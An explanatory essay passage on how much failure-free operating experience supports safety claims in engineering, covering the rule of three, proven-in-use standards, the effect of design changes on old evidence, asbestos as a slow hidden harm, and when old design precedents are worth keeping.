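Engineers need roughly 100,000 structure-years without a failure to support a claim that the yearly failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000, about the average for the Eurocode wind designs. With 10,000 failure-free structure-years, they can only support a claim that the rate is at most 3 in 10,000, though it may be much lower. Even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, more than three times the Eurocode average, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 structure-years.

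The calculation assumes that the structure-years are independent and that each involves typical exposure to the hazard. Ten thousand houses in one valley provide 100,000 structure-years in a decade, but almost no evidence about earthquakes if none occurred. For an occasional hazard, counting exposures is better. If one house in 400 has a serious fire each year, 100,000 house-years include about 250 fires. If no floor collapsed in any of them, the upper bound on the chance of collapse is 3/250, or 1.2 percent per fire.

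A good record also has to be complete. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) states that the units and their environments must be similar, someone must be able to observe and record every failure, and the record must include the time each unit was in use. Repairing a software bug usually creates a different component, with a new record. Under the international standard the paper cites, even the lowest level of safety claim requires 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, that supports a rate of at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

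Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 machines had run for a total of about 50,000 hours by the day before the first overdose. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because it in effect counts each treatment as an hour. They also credit the Ariane 4 guidance unit with 116 successful flights, many of them after the Ariane 5 failure. Even that total only supports an upper bound of 2.6 percent on the probability of failure per flight, and the bound applies to a flight path that Ariane 5 did not follow.

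A record that includes every failure can still be misleading if it leaves out details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider driving software that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They show that if a log doesn't distinguish the two, it can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

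### What a change does to the evidence

Changing a design adds a doubt that the old record cannot remove. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much this doubt matters. Let pA be the known failure probability of the old system and c the engineer's confidence that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system fails with probability pA if the engineer is right and fails every time if the engineer is wrong:

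expected failure probability ≤ c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − pA)c

If pA is 3 in 100,000 and the engineer is 99 percent confident, the result is about 1 percent, more than 300 times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the engineer's 1 percent doubt, so a longer record for the old system would hardly reduce it.

This worst case is deliberately extreme, since few mistakes make a product fail every time. Suppose tests of the new design show that its failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 even if the engineer is wrong. The expected failure probability is then 0.99 × 0.00003 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 4 in 100,000. A moderate amount of evidence about the new design can therefore be more useful than a much larger amount about the old one. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) likewise warns that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in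 the old data.

An improvement can even weaken the evidence from a successful test. Littlewood and colleagues found that applying beliefs about the old system to the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new one is certainly better. Suppose an old design is equally likely to be almost perfect or to fail once in ten trials. A hundred trials without a failure practically rule out the bad version. Now suppose a modification improves only the bad version, so that it fails once in a thousand trials. The new design is at least as good in either case, but because its remaining fault is harder to detect, there is still a 48 percent chance after a hundred successful trials that it is the imperfect version.

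Evidence from past operation still has some value after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. They assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 winter trials without a failure count as much as about 120 summer trials. With 200 successful summer trials, the winter record raises the guaranteed confidence in the safety claim from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, and further winter trials add little. These figures depend on the assumptions, so an engineer cannot apply them to a bracket or a bridge. The example is also a favorable case, because the car was unchanged and the new conditions were probably easier.

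### The case against deference

Experience mainly removes dangers that cause frequent, visible and traceable failures, such as a chair leg that snaps. Asbestos caused no such failures. Builders used it for decades to insulate pipes and protect steel from fire, and it did both jobs well. But its fibers cause lung diseases, including mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears twenty to fifty years after exposure. Workers had often left the building long before they became ill.

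The rule of three would not have revealed the danger of asbestos. Ten thousand buildings observed for ten years and a thousand observed for a hundred both provide 100,000 structure-years, but the ten-year record contains no evidence about a disease that takes at least twenty years to appear. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many people they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to buildings. A thorough search for harm from asbestos would have required medical records as well as reports of structural damage.

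Following existing designs closely also preserves safety margins that are no longer needed and strength that was always in the wrong place. In the Eurocode study, better wind models reduced the average required strength by 30 percent without raising the calculated probability of failure. Unnecessary margins can do harm too, because extra material costs money and producing it causes pollution.

Old approvals can keep newer safety rules from applying. The FAA found that many newly built aircraft did not have to meet recent standards because manufacturers had developed them by amending old designs. But making every change difficult can also hold back safety improvements. Before 1957, a manufacturer needed a new approval to replace an airplane's piston engines with turboprops. The regulator dropped this requirement for large transport airplanes because it recognized that turboprops could make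 them considerably safer and more reliable.

### The reply from caution

A defender of precedent can accept the asbestos example and still doubt that it favors new materials. A new insulation material has an even shorter record, so it is also untested for diseases that take decades to appear. The example is a good reason to study slow harms in both old and new materials, but it doesn't justify replacing a familiar material with an unfamiliar one without evidence that the familiar one is worse.

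Old rules may also protect people from dangers too rare for any one person to learn about from experience. A commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* recalled the economist Ron Heiner's argument that people develop rules against large but infrequent risks. People have to follow such rules even when their own experience suggests they are unnecessary, because most who break them will suffer no harm. Another commenter doubted that humanity has much such protection and attributed its survival mainly to luck and limited capabilities. Both could be right about different hazards, since people can only develop rules from dangers that someone survived and remembered.

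An engineer can estimate whether a feature is worth keeping without knowing its purpose. Suppose the feature adds $200 to the cost of a house. If it is protective, removing it would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an accident that causes $10 million of harm. Over fifty years, that is $5,000 of expected harm. Keeping the feature is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it is protective exceeds 4 percent (200/5,000). If it cost $6,000, it would not be worth keeping on these figures even if it were certain to be protective. The estimates will be rough, but they limit how much is worth spending on a feature just because it might have a purpose.

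When removing a feature looks worthwhile, a small trial limits the damage from a mistake. If leaving it out causes 1 percent of products to fail each year, a trial of 100 products over five years should produce about five failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 percent. Selling 50,000 at once would cause about 500 failures in the first year. But the trial would almost certainly miss a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and it would be too short to detect a disease like mesothelioma. A trial is also of little use for a design that people can copy as soon as they see it, like the fusion generator. The engineer needs separate evidence about such hazards before releasing even a few products.
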